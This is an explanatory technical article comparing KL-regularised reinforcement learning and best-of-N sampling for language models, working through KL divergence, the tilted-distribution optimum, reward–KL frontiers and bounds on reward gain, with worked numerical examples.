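# KL-Regularised Reinforcement Learning and Best-of-N Sampling: Reward against Divergence from a Reference Policy

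## Reward, divergence and the two methods

KL-regularised reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling are two ways to make a language model's responses score higher on some measure of quality. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, with a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Best-of-N sampling leaves the parameters unchanged. The model generates N responses to the same prompt, a scoring function rates them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Both methods shift the distribution of responses away from the original model's. Researchers compare the methods by the score each reaches for a given shift, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

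### Policies, rewards and the reference policy

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For each prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses y. In reinforcement learning this distribution is the policy, written π(y|x).

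Textbook reinforcement learning usually involves a long series of actions in a changing environment. Language-model training is often simpler because the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as one action, and the response does not determine the next prompt (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The reward r(x, y) is a number that rates a response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human comparisons between responses. These comparisons give information only about differences in reward (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution, and is usually 1 for correct and 0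 for incorrect. The expected reward of a policy is its average reward over the responses it generates. For a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, this is the success rate.

The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before optimisation. In practice it is a frozen copy, usually of a model already fine-tuned on example responses.

### KL divergence

The KL divergence of a new policy from the reference is an average of log ratios:

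KL(π‖π_ref) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

A toy model from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, makes the calculation easy. The model has only two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2. Suppose a new policy gives the good response 3/4 and the bad one 1/4. Then:

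KL(new‖reference) = 3/4 · ln(0.75/0.5) + 1/4 · ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats

Swapping the two policies gives a different number, because the average now runs over the reference policy's responses:

KL(reference‖new) = 1/2 · ln(0.5/0.75) + 1/2 · ln(0.5/0.25) = −0.203 + 0.347 = 0.144 nats

The difference is small here, but it can be infinite. If the new policy never produces the bad response, KL(new‖reference) is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, but KL(reference‖new) is infinite because the reference policy still produces that response.

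KL(new‖reference) is large when the new policy often produces responses that the reference policy rarely would. It rises comparatively little when the new policy drops some of the reference policy's responses. KL(reference‖new) grows when the new policy rarely produces responses that were common before. Most language-model training penalises KL(new‖reference), often called the reverse KL in the literature. This penalty is also practical to estimate because it is an average over the new policy's own responses, which training generates anyway. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that keeping the penalty finite permanently rules out any response to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Language models normally give every token sequence some probability, however small, so in practice the penalty discourages unlikely responses but does not forbid them.

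The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so its log ratio is a sum over tokens:

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t ( log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. Small changes to each token's probability add up over a response. If the new policy makes each token of a 200-token response 5 per cent more likely, the log ratio is 200 × ln 1.05, about 9.8 nats, and the whole response is some 17,000 times more likely. A KL in nats therefore means little without the length of the responses. Training code estimates the KL by adding up these token terms on sampled responses, and the section on audits of training code explains why the choice of estimator matters.

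### Why stay near the reference

The most common reason to penalise divergence is that the reward is imperfect. A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, often generated by the reference policy, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike those responses. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* partly to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. Without the penalty, training can lead to overoptimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

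The reward may also leave out part of the task on purpose. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a story's continuation and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

If one response has the highest reward, a policy that maximises reward alone should produce it every time. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) presents the KL penalty as the term that prevents this loss of diversity. It also gives the objective a Bayesian reading, in which the reference policy acts as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

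Finally, the reference policy has many abilities that the reward does not measure and that developers want to keep. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the loss of earlier abilities tracked the divergence from the initial model with an R² of 0.96, even though they measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. However, they measured KL(reference‖new), the reverse of the usual penalty, KL(new‖reference).

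KL is at best a rough proxy for any of these concerns. Suppose the reference policy opens 1 per cent of its responses with "Sure", and the new policy always opens with "Sure" and then continues as the reference would. The change is trivial, but the KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Now suppose the reference policy gives a particular harmful response with probability one in a million, and the new policy gives it 1 per cent of the time but is otherwise unchanged. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats.

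### The penalised and constrained objectives

KL-regularised reinforcement learning puts a price on divergence:

maximise E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

E[r] is the expected reward, and the penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence. Ziegler and colleagues implemented the penalty by changing the reward to r − β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. The average of this changed reward over the policy's own responses equals the penalised objective.

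The constrained version sets a budget instead of a price:

maximise E[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K

β plays the part of the Lagrange multiplier, the price at which the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one. In the two-response model, a budget of 0.131 nats lets the good response have a probability of at most 3/4. The penalised objective peaks at the same 3/4 when β is 1/ln 3, about 0.91, and around that point extra divergence buys reward at a rate of 0.91 per nat. A smaller β corresponds to a larger budget. At β = 0 the reference policy drops out of the objective altogether. For any positive β the exact solution is the tilted distribution, the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β), which the next section derives.

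Values of β are hard to compare across papers because they depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the solution as dividing β by ten. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses, but still used β = 0.1 for one summarisation dataset and 0.03 for another.

They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore set a target KL and adjusted β by at most 2 per cent at a time, raising it when the measured divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Over 24-token continuations, 10 nats is roughly 0.4 nats per token, a considerable change from the reference policy.

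### From control theory to language models

The objective predates its use in language models. Dymetman (2026) traces it in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. In KL control, a controller receives a reward for the task and a penalty for departing from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the idea in *Sequence Tutor* to recurrent neural networks that generated melodies and molecules. They trained a network on data, kept a fixed copy as the prior, and used reinforcement learning to impose rules of music theory or to favour drug-like molecules.

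In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues brought the approach to large pretrained language models, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and a reward model they trained on human choices. The same objective later became a standard part of RLHF.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N needs no training beyond whatever produced the reward. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Draw N independent responses from the reference policy.
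2. Score each one with the reward.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, but the returned responses follow a new distribution, so it defines a policy with its own expected reward and KL divergence. With N = 1, this policy is the reference policy. In the two-response model, best-of-N returns the bad response only if all N draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^N. Best-of-2 therefore returns the good response 3/4 of the time, which makes it the same as the new policy in the worked example above.

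N controls the trade-off between reward and divergence, as β does in reinforcement learning, but it can take only whole-number values. Best-of-N selection depends only on how the reward ranks the responses, whereas the penalised objective also takes into account the size of the differences in reward. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of compute once, during training, while best-of-N requires N generations for every response it returns. Developers can avoid this repeated computation by fine-tuning a model on the selected responses, a procedure that Lambert treats separately as rejection sampling.

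### Policy-gradient training

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses a policy gradient. One round of training has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The current policy generates one or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. **Score.** The reward function rates each response. In the classic form, the code then subtracts β times the log ratio.
3. **Subtract a baseline.** The baseline is an estimate of the reward to expect on that prompt, such as the average over other responses to it. The remainder is the advantage.
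4. **Update.** A gradient step raises the log-probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

The next round samples from the updated policy. A baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes the gradient estimates less noisy. Suppose one of four responses to a maths problem is correct, so the average reward is 0.25. With that average as the baseline, the correct response has an advantage (reward minus baseline) of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

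Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), can take several gradient steps on one batch. It clips the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled, which removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Its baseline comes from a value function, an additional network that predicts the remaining reward at each token.

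DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in its DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO drops PPO's value function and instead samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It keeps PPO's clipping, and its standard form puts the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

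### Two different limits on movement

PPO's clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but clipping compares it with the recent version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the fixed reference. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), the policy from step k generates the responses at that step and is the point of comparison for clipping. A separate term penalises divergence from the reference, which is the policy from which training started.

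Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, so it does not limit how far the policy can move over many batches. If each of ten successive batches raises a token's probability by 20 per cent, the token ends up about six times as likely as at the start, though no single update was large. Clipping may also have no effect, because Lambert notes that many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch, and at that step the policy is still the version that generated the data.

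The term "KL penalty" can refer to a penalty on divergence from a fixed reference policy or from the recent policy that generated the data. The controlled experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) train models from scratch, with no separate reference policy, and their GRPO baseline uses the second kind of penalty. Removing this penalty made training collapse when reward was sparse. This is evidence that the penalty helps keep updates stable, but it does not show that staying near a fixed reference is useful.

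### Reading a reward–KL curve

A reward–KL curve has divergence from the reference on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. Some authors plot the win rate instead, the probability that a response from the new policy has higher reward than one from the reference policy. Each value of N gives one point for best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, a point may be a finished run at one value of β or a checkpoint partway through a run. For best-of-N in the two-response model, the points are:

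| N | Expected reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.459 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.668 |

The curve flattens as divergence grows: the first 0.131 nats raise expected reward by 0.25, while going from N = 4 to N = 8 adds 0.209 nats and raises it by less than 0.06. With only two possible responses, a single probability describes the whole policy, so these points also lie on the reward–KL frontier, the highest expected reward that any policy can reach at each divergence. With realistic numbers of responses, a policy can fall below the frontier, with a lower expected reward than another policy at the same divergence.

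Comparing two methods fairly means comparing their rewards at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Final scores alone can mislead, because a method may score higher only by moving further from the reference, and PPO typically moves much further than best-of-N. The choice of reward also matters, since proxy reward can rise steadily while true reward falls.

Ziegler and colleagues made an early plot of reward against divergence for a 124-million-parameter model, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Because they knew the reward exactly, they could estimate the best achievable curve by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, PPO was still well below that curve, but longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the estimate would have required too many samples, because the reweighting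 then depends on continuations that the reference policy almost never produces.

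## Theory: the highest expected reward at a given divergence

The optimal policy is a reweighting of the reference policy, so Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best achievable reward–KL curve by reweighting samples from the reference policy. The curve's shape and the limits on what any training method can achieve also follow from this fact, with a few lines of algebra.

### The tilted distribution

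For a single prompt, the tilted distribution is:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. If one response has a reward β higher than another, tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e, about 2.72. Responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities.

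To see why this is the optimum, take any policy π and write out its divergence from the tilted distribution:

KL(π‖π_β) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π_β(y)]

= KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[r]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π_β)

The left-hand side is the penalised objective. On the right, β · log Z is the same for every policy, and KL(π‖π_β) is zero when π is the tilted distribution and positive otherwise. The tilted distribution is therefore the only optimum, where the objective equals β · log Z. Any other policy falls short by exactly β times its divergence from the tilted distribution. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls this shortfall regret.

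Maximising the objective is thus the same as minimising the divergence from a fixed target. If the model cannot represent the target exactly, the policy with the highest objective is still the one with the smallest KL(π‖π_β) among those it can represent. Dymetman describes training as a projection of the target onto the set of available policies. Training starts at the reference policy, so moving the policy closer to the target usually moves it further from the reference.

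Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, tilting multiplies these probabilities by 1, e and e², giving 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478. Their sum is Z = 2.793, and dividing by Z gives the tilted distribution, about (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Expected reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, at a divergence of 0.32 nats. The objective is 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03, which equals log Z.

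A policy that always gives the third response has a higher expected reward, 2, but its divergence is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Its objective is 0.39, lower than the reference policy's 0.70.

### The frontier and its slope

Write R_β for the expected reward of the tilted distribution and K_β for its divergence from the reference. Because KL(π‖π_β) is never negative, the identity gives a limit for every policy π:

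E_π[r] ≤ R_β + β · (KL(π‖π_ref) − K_β)

On a plot of reward against divergence, the right-hand side is a straight line with slope β that passes through the tilted distribution's point. No policy lies above this line, so no policy with a divergence of K_β or less has a higher expected reward than R_β. The tilted distribution is on the frontier, and β is the frontier's slope there. In the three-response example, reducing β moves the policy along the frontier as follows:

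| β | Tilted distribution | Expected reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.33, 0.32, 0.35) | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | (0.04, 0.16, 0.80) | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | (0.00, 0.03, 0.97) | 1.97 | 1.47 |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Between β = 2 and β = 1, expected reward rises by about 1.3 units per nat of extra divergence, which lies between the slopes at the two ends. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the frontier in the same way, as the set of tilted distributions produced by sweeping the coefficient. Along the whole curve, each additional nat adds less reward than the one before. Dymetman's appendix shows that as 1/β increases, expected reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution, so further tilting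 adds little once nearly all the probability is on responses with similar rewards.

Policies below the frontier can diverge from the reference policy much more than their expected reward requires. A policy that gives the third response 67.5 per cent of the time and the first response otherwise also has an expected reward of 1.35. Its divergence is 0.68 nats, more than twice the minimum, because it never gives the second response, which the reference policy often produces and which has a higher reward than the first.

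Policies close to the frontier also differ little from one another. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the tilted distribution is the unique solution for a given KL budget, and that any policy within the budget whose expected reward is within ε of the best has a divergence of at most ε/β from the tilted distribution. In the example with β = 1, a policy that stays within the budget of 0.32 nats and comes within 0.01 of the best expected reward must be within 0.01 nats of the tilted distribution. The guarantee weakens as β falls. At β = 0.01, the same gap in reward allows a divergence of 1 nat, so two policies with almost equal rewards can behave quite differently.

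### Gaussian rewards and the square-root law

The frontier has a simple formula when the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Tilting multiplies the density of each reward value by exp(r/β):

exp(−(r − m)²/2σ²) · exp(r/β) is proportional to exp(−(r − m − σ²/β)²/2σ²)

The result is another Gaussian with the same standard deviation and a mean higher by σ²/β. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same standard deviation is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ². This is also the divergence between the two policies, since tilting changes a response's probability only through its reward. Therefore:

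gain = σ²/β and K = σ²/(2β²)

Eliminating β leaves:

gain = σ · √(2K)

With σ = 1, a gain of 1 requires a divergence of 0.5 nats, a gain of 2 requires 2 nats and a gain of 4 requires 8 nats. Doubling the gain quadruples the required divergence.

For other reward distributions the formula is an approximation that is most accurate near the reference policy. In the three-response example the standard deviation of the reward is 0.78. At 0.08 nats the formula predicts a gain of 0.32, and the true gain is 0.33. At 1.61 nats it predicts 1.40, but the gain cannot exceed 1.30, because the reference policy's expected reward is 0.70 and no response has a reward above 2.

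### A limit for every policy

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, showed that the square-root formula is an upper limit for a broad class of rewards. The reward must be sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, meaning that extreme rewards are no more common than under some Gaussian distribution. Formally, with m again the mean reward, some σ must satisfy the following for every number t:

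log E_ref[exp(t · (r − m))] ≤ t²σ²/2

Under this condition, the gain of any policy with divergence K is at most σ√(2K). The proof needs only the identity above. Since KL(π‖π_β) cannot be negative, a policy's expected reward is at most βK + β · log Z. Setting t = 1/β in the condition shows that β · log Z is at most m + σ²/(2β), so:

gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β, and the right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K).

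The σ in this condition can be larger than the standard deviation. In the three-response example, putting the standard deviation of 0.78 into the formula at β = 1 gives a limit of 0.63, but the actual gain is 0.65. Rewards that span a range of width w always satisfy the condition with σ = w/2, which is 1 here and gives a valid limit of 0.80.

The limit applies to reinforcement learning, best-of-N and any future method. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm therefore cannot exceed it, and that raising it requires a reference policy whose rewards have fatter tails. With somewhat fatter tails, which Mroueh calls sub-gamma, the limit includes an extra term proportional to K, so the gain in reward can grow linearly with divergence.

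If the tails are fatter still, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high expected reward at any positive divergence, however small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed rewards, for which the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The policy moves a tiny amount of probability to responses with enormous rewards.

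For example, suppose the chance that a reference response has a reward above t is 1/t². Rewards above 10,000 have probability one in 100 million. Raising that probability to one in a thousand requires a divergence of about 0.01 nats and increases expected reward by about 20. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t), raising the probability of rewards above 10,000 to one in a thousand would require about 10 nats and increase expected reward by only about 10.

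This is mainly a warning about rewards with no upper limit. A model with a finite context window has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, though they can behave that way over a wide range. Kwa and colleagues tested Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat and found that the scores were approximately Gaussian. Its scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify.

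### Estimating the frontier for a real model

For an actual language model, the frontier can be estimated without assuming any particular shape for the reward distribution. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived an exact formula for the gain:

gain = β · [KL(π_β‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_β)]

It follows from applying the identity to the reference policy, whose objective is its expected reward, and subtracting the result from the identity for the tilted distribution. In the three-response example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.323 and 0.327 nats, which sum to the gain of 0.650.

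Monteiro Paes and colleagues present the formula as disproving the square-root law, but it only rules out a square-root law that holds for every reward. For Gaussian rewards, their formula gives exactly σ√(2K).

The gain can be rewritten so that it depends only on samples from the reference policy. To estimate it, one draws many responses to a prompt, weights each by exp(r/β), and compares the weighted average reward with the plain average. The same weights give an estimate of the divergence, and repeating the calculation for a range of β values traces the frontier before any training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model that responds to harmful prompts. They used 10,000 responses per prompt, although the estimated gain usually stabilised with fewer than 1,000. Best-of-N came close to the estimated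 frontier, while the reinforcement-learning runs fell well below it.

Like Ziegler and colleagues' estimate, this one is least reliable far from the reference, at small β. The estimated reward cannot exceed the highest reward in the sample, and the estimated divergence cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of samples (6.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 9.2 nats for 10,000). A frontier estimated from too few samples therefore flattens too early, and a method far from the reference can look closer to optimal than it is.

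### Rewards of 0 or 1

With a verifiable reward, the frontier depends on the reference policy only through its success rate, p. Tilting multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). If the tilted distribution succeeds with probability s, its divergence from the reference is:

K = s · log(s/p) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − p))

This is the smallest divergence at which any policy can succeed with probability s. The table gives its value in nats for three reference policies:

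| Reference success rate | Cost of 50% success | Cost of 90% success | Cost of 99% success | Cost of full correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.61 |

A policy that always answers correctly must diverge from the reference policy by at least log(1/p), where p is the reference's probability of answering correctly. This minimum is finite for any prompt on which the reference sometimes succeeds, and it is fairly small even when success is rare. If the reference succeeds only once in a million attempts, the minimum is 13.8 nats, or less than 0.03 nats per token over a 500-token response. Such a policy can still be hard to find, because training would rarely sample a correct response to learn from.

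The policy that achieves full correctness at the lowest cost is the filtered model, which is the reference policy conditioned on correctness. It gives incorrect responses zero probability and divides the reference probability of each correct response by p. For any policy q that is always correct:

KL(q‖π_ref) = log(1/p) + KL(q‖filtered model)

The last term is the divergence added by choosing among correct responses differently from the reference. Suppose the reference succeeds 10 per cent of the time, through 100 correct responses with probability 0.001 each. The filtered model's divergence from the reference is 2.3 nats, while that of a policy that always gives the same correct response is 6.9 nats. Both have the same expected reward, so they score equally under an objective with no KL penalty. With a penalty, the tilted distribution keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among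 correct responses at every β, and it approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero. Models trained with small penalties often lose this variety, partly because they cannot represent the filtered model.

Dymetman argues that a target success rate is easier to interpret than β. Reaching 90 per cent success requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10 per cent of the time, but 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. The same β therefore sets different targets for models of different strength.

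### Dividing a budget across prompts

Training covers many prompts, and researchers usually report the average divergence over them, which doesn't specify how much divergence each prompt should have. Yang and colleagues apply the limit to every prompt separately, whereas Mroueh constrains only the average. With an average constraint, the best solution is a tilted distribution for each prompt with the same β throughout. β is the slope of a prompt's expected reward against its divergence, so if it differed between prompts, moving some divergence from a prompt with a low slope to one with a high slope would raise average reward without changing the average divergence.

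A common β does not mean equal divergence. With Gaussian rewards, a prompt whose reward has standard deviation σ receives σ²/(2β²) nats, so tripling σ multiplies the divergence by nine. Consider two equally common kinds of prompt, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and an average budget of 1 nat:

| Division of the budget | Gain where σ = 1 | Gain where σ = 3 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat each | 1.41 | 4.24 | 2.83 |
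| Same β: 0.2 and 1.8 nats | 0.63 | 5.69 | 3.16 |

Using the same β for every prompt raises the average gain by about 12 per cent over using equal divergence on every prompt. In general, the gain increases by a factor equal to the root-mean-square σ divided by the average σ, which is 1 when every prompt has the same spread of rewards. A method that uses equal divergence on every prompt can therefore be optimal for each prompt and still fall below the frontier for the average.

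With 0/1 rewards, using the same β for every prompt concentrates the divergence on prompts of intermediate difficulty. A β of 0.23 multiplies the odds of success by 81, which raises a prompt's success rate from 10 to 90 per cent and uses 1.76 nats. A prompt that starts at 50 per cent reaches 99 per cent but uses only 0.63 nats, because it has little room to improve. A prompt that starts at 0.1 per cent reaches only 7.5 per cent and uses 0.25 nats.

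This analysis assumes that the scale of the reward reflects quality. If a reward model's scores vary more on some kinds of prompt for reasons unrelated to quality, a policy trained with the same β for every prompt will still diverge more from the reference on those prompts.

### The objective as Bayesian inference

The objective can be read in Bayesian terms, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, Z as the normalising constant and the tilted distribution as the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is the right way to understand the whole method. On their account, training is variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the member with the smallest KL divergence from it. The identity supports this directly, because raising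 the objective is the same as reducing the policy's divergence from the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that it was already known in research on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference.

The Bayesian reading is literal if r/β is the log probability that a response is acceptable, because the tilted distribution is then the reference policy conditioned on acceptability. The filtered model is the extreme case, in which each response has probability 0 or 1 of being acceptable. With an ordinary reward model, exp(r/β) is only analogous to evidence, and the developer sets its weight by choosing β.

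This view is useful in practice because it separates the choice of target distribution from the method of reaching it. A poor result may mean that the target was wrong or that training did not get close to it, and these problems have different remedies. The target can also be reached without reinforcement learning. Drawing from the reference policy until a response passes the check samples exactly from the filtered model and takes 1/p draws per response on average.

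Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation fails without the KL term, while generative distributional control performs comparably to KL-regularised training. Generative distributional control minimises KL(target‖policy), which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that KL-regularised training works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. This is good evidence that matching a target is enough, but it does not establish whether a tilted version of the reference policy is the right target.

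For many uses, preserving the reference policy's variety may not be desirable. Someone who asks for a diagnosis or a proof wants the best response the model can give, but in the three-response example the tilted distribution at β = 1 still gives the worst response 18 per cent of the time. If variety is valuable, as when a user wants ten different drafts, developers can reward it directly. Staying close to the reference preserves only the variety the reference already has, including variety nobody wants. On this view, the penalty guards against errors in the reward and unstable training, and with a perfect reward β should be as close to zero as possible.

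Korbak and colleagues accept that one might want only the best output in tasks such as translation and summarisation, but argue that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is and that the single most likely output is often poor. The second point is weak here, because the most likely output is not generally the one with the highest reward. Their position is stronger where the reward covers only part of what matters. For example, a developer who wants a model to write as before but without offensive language has no use for the single least offensive sentence. The reference policy supplies what the reward leaves out.

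## Theory: how close best-of-N comes to the frontier

Best-of-N uses neither β nor the tilted distribution, yet it came close to the frontier that Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated. Theory explains much of this, but how close best-of-N comes depends on how performance is measured. Its win rate is almost optimal whatever the distribution of rewards. When the reward is 0 or 1, best-of-N is exactly optimal on each prompt. In general, the gap in expected reward depends on how the rewards are distributed and can be large.

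### The distribution of the selected response

Beirami and colleagues derive the best-of-N distribution by placing all possible responses to a prompt along a line from 0 to 1, in order of increasing reward. Each response covers a stretch of the line equal in length to its probability under the reference policy. Sampling from the reference policy is then the same as picking a uniformly random point on the line and returning the response that covers it.

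Best-of-N picks N random points and returns the response under the one furthest to the right. The chance that all N points fall to the left of a position u is u^N. Best-of-N therefore returns the response that covers the stretch from a to b with probability:

b^N − a^N

In the three-response example, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The responses cover the intervals of cumulative probability from 0 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 1. Best-of-2 returns them with probabilities 0.5² = 0.25, 0.8² − 0.5² = 0.39 and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

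A response at position u on the line has a higher reward than a fraction u of the reference policy's responses, so u is also its percentile. If every response covers only a tiny stretch of the line, best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at u by N·u^(N−1), the slope of u^N. With N = 16, the best responses become 16 times as likely, while a response at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The tilted distribution instead weights the reference policy's responses by exp(reward/β). How close best-of-N comes to the frontier depends on how similar these two weights are.

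### The KL formula

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference policy is the average of the logarithm of this weight. The rightmost of N uniform points has an average log u of −1/N, so, as the derivation in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) shows:

KL = log N + (N − 1) · E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula gives 0.19 nats for N = 2, 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 5.91 nats for N = 1,000. Because it needs only N, many papers have used it to place best-of-N on reward–KL plots without measuring the KL divergence.

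Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. It treats every point on the line as a separate outcome, but all the points in one stretch produce the same response. For a response that covers the stretch from a to b, the formula counts the integral of N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) over the stretch. The response's true contribution is:

(b^N − a^N) · log[(b^N − a^N)/(b − a)]

The first quantity exceeds the second by b^N − a^N times the KL divergence of the winning point's distribution within the stretch from the uniform distribution there. KL divergence is never negative, so the formula never underestimates the total.

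The two-response model shows how large the error can be. Its true KL never exceeds ln 2, because a policy that always gives the good response only doubles that response's probability. The formula grows without limit:

| N | True KL (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 0.668 | 1.204 |
| 64 | 0.693 | 3.174 |

The error is small when the N draws are unlikely to include the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two independent draws from the reference policy are identical. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is accurate when N²δ is much smaller than 1. For δ = 10⁻⁶ and N = 16, the error is below 0.0005 nats.

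Long, open-ended responses usually meet this condition, but short factual answers may not. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B IT on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", with the log-probability of the response as the reward. The formula's value was already well above the true divergence at an N of about 20.

The true divergence can also rise in steps. In another of their examples, the best of five responses has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. At N = 100, best-of-N nearly always returns the second-best response, and its divergence is about 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The true divergence rises again only when N is large enough for the best response to appear among the samples, and eventually reaches ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats.

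Beirami and colleagues proposed replacing the formula with an estimate that also uses ε, the reference probability of the response that best-of-N returns. The estimate stays close to the formula when Nε is small and approaches log(1/ε) when Nε is large. In the two-response model at N = 8, it gives 0.672 nats, and the true divergence is 0.668. They conjecture that the estimate is never below the true divergence on average, and this held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

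Plots that use the formula overstate best-of-N's divergence, so its real trade-off between reward and divergence is at least as good as they show. If such a plot shows best-of-N beating reinforcement learning at equal divergence, correcting the divergence can only widen the lead.

### Win rate against KL

If there are no ties, best-of-N beats a single response from the reference policy with probability N/(N + 1). The single response and the N candidates all come from the same policy, so each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the best, and the single response is best with probability 1/(N + 1). Beirami and colleagues proved that when ties count as half a win, N/(N + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate, and that the bound is close when every response is improbable.

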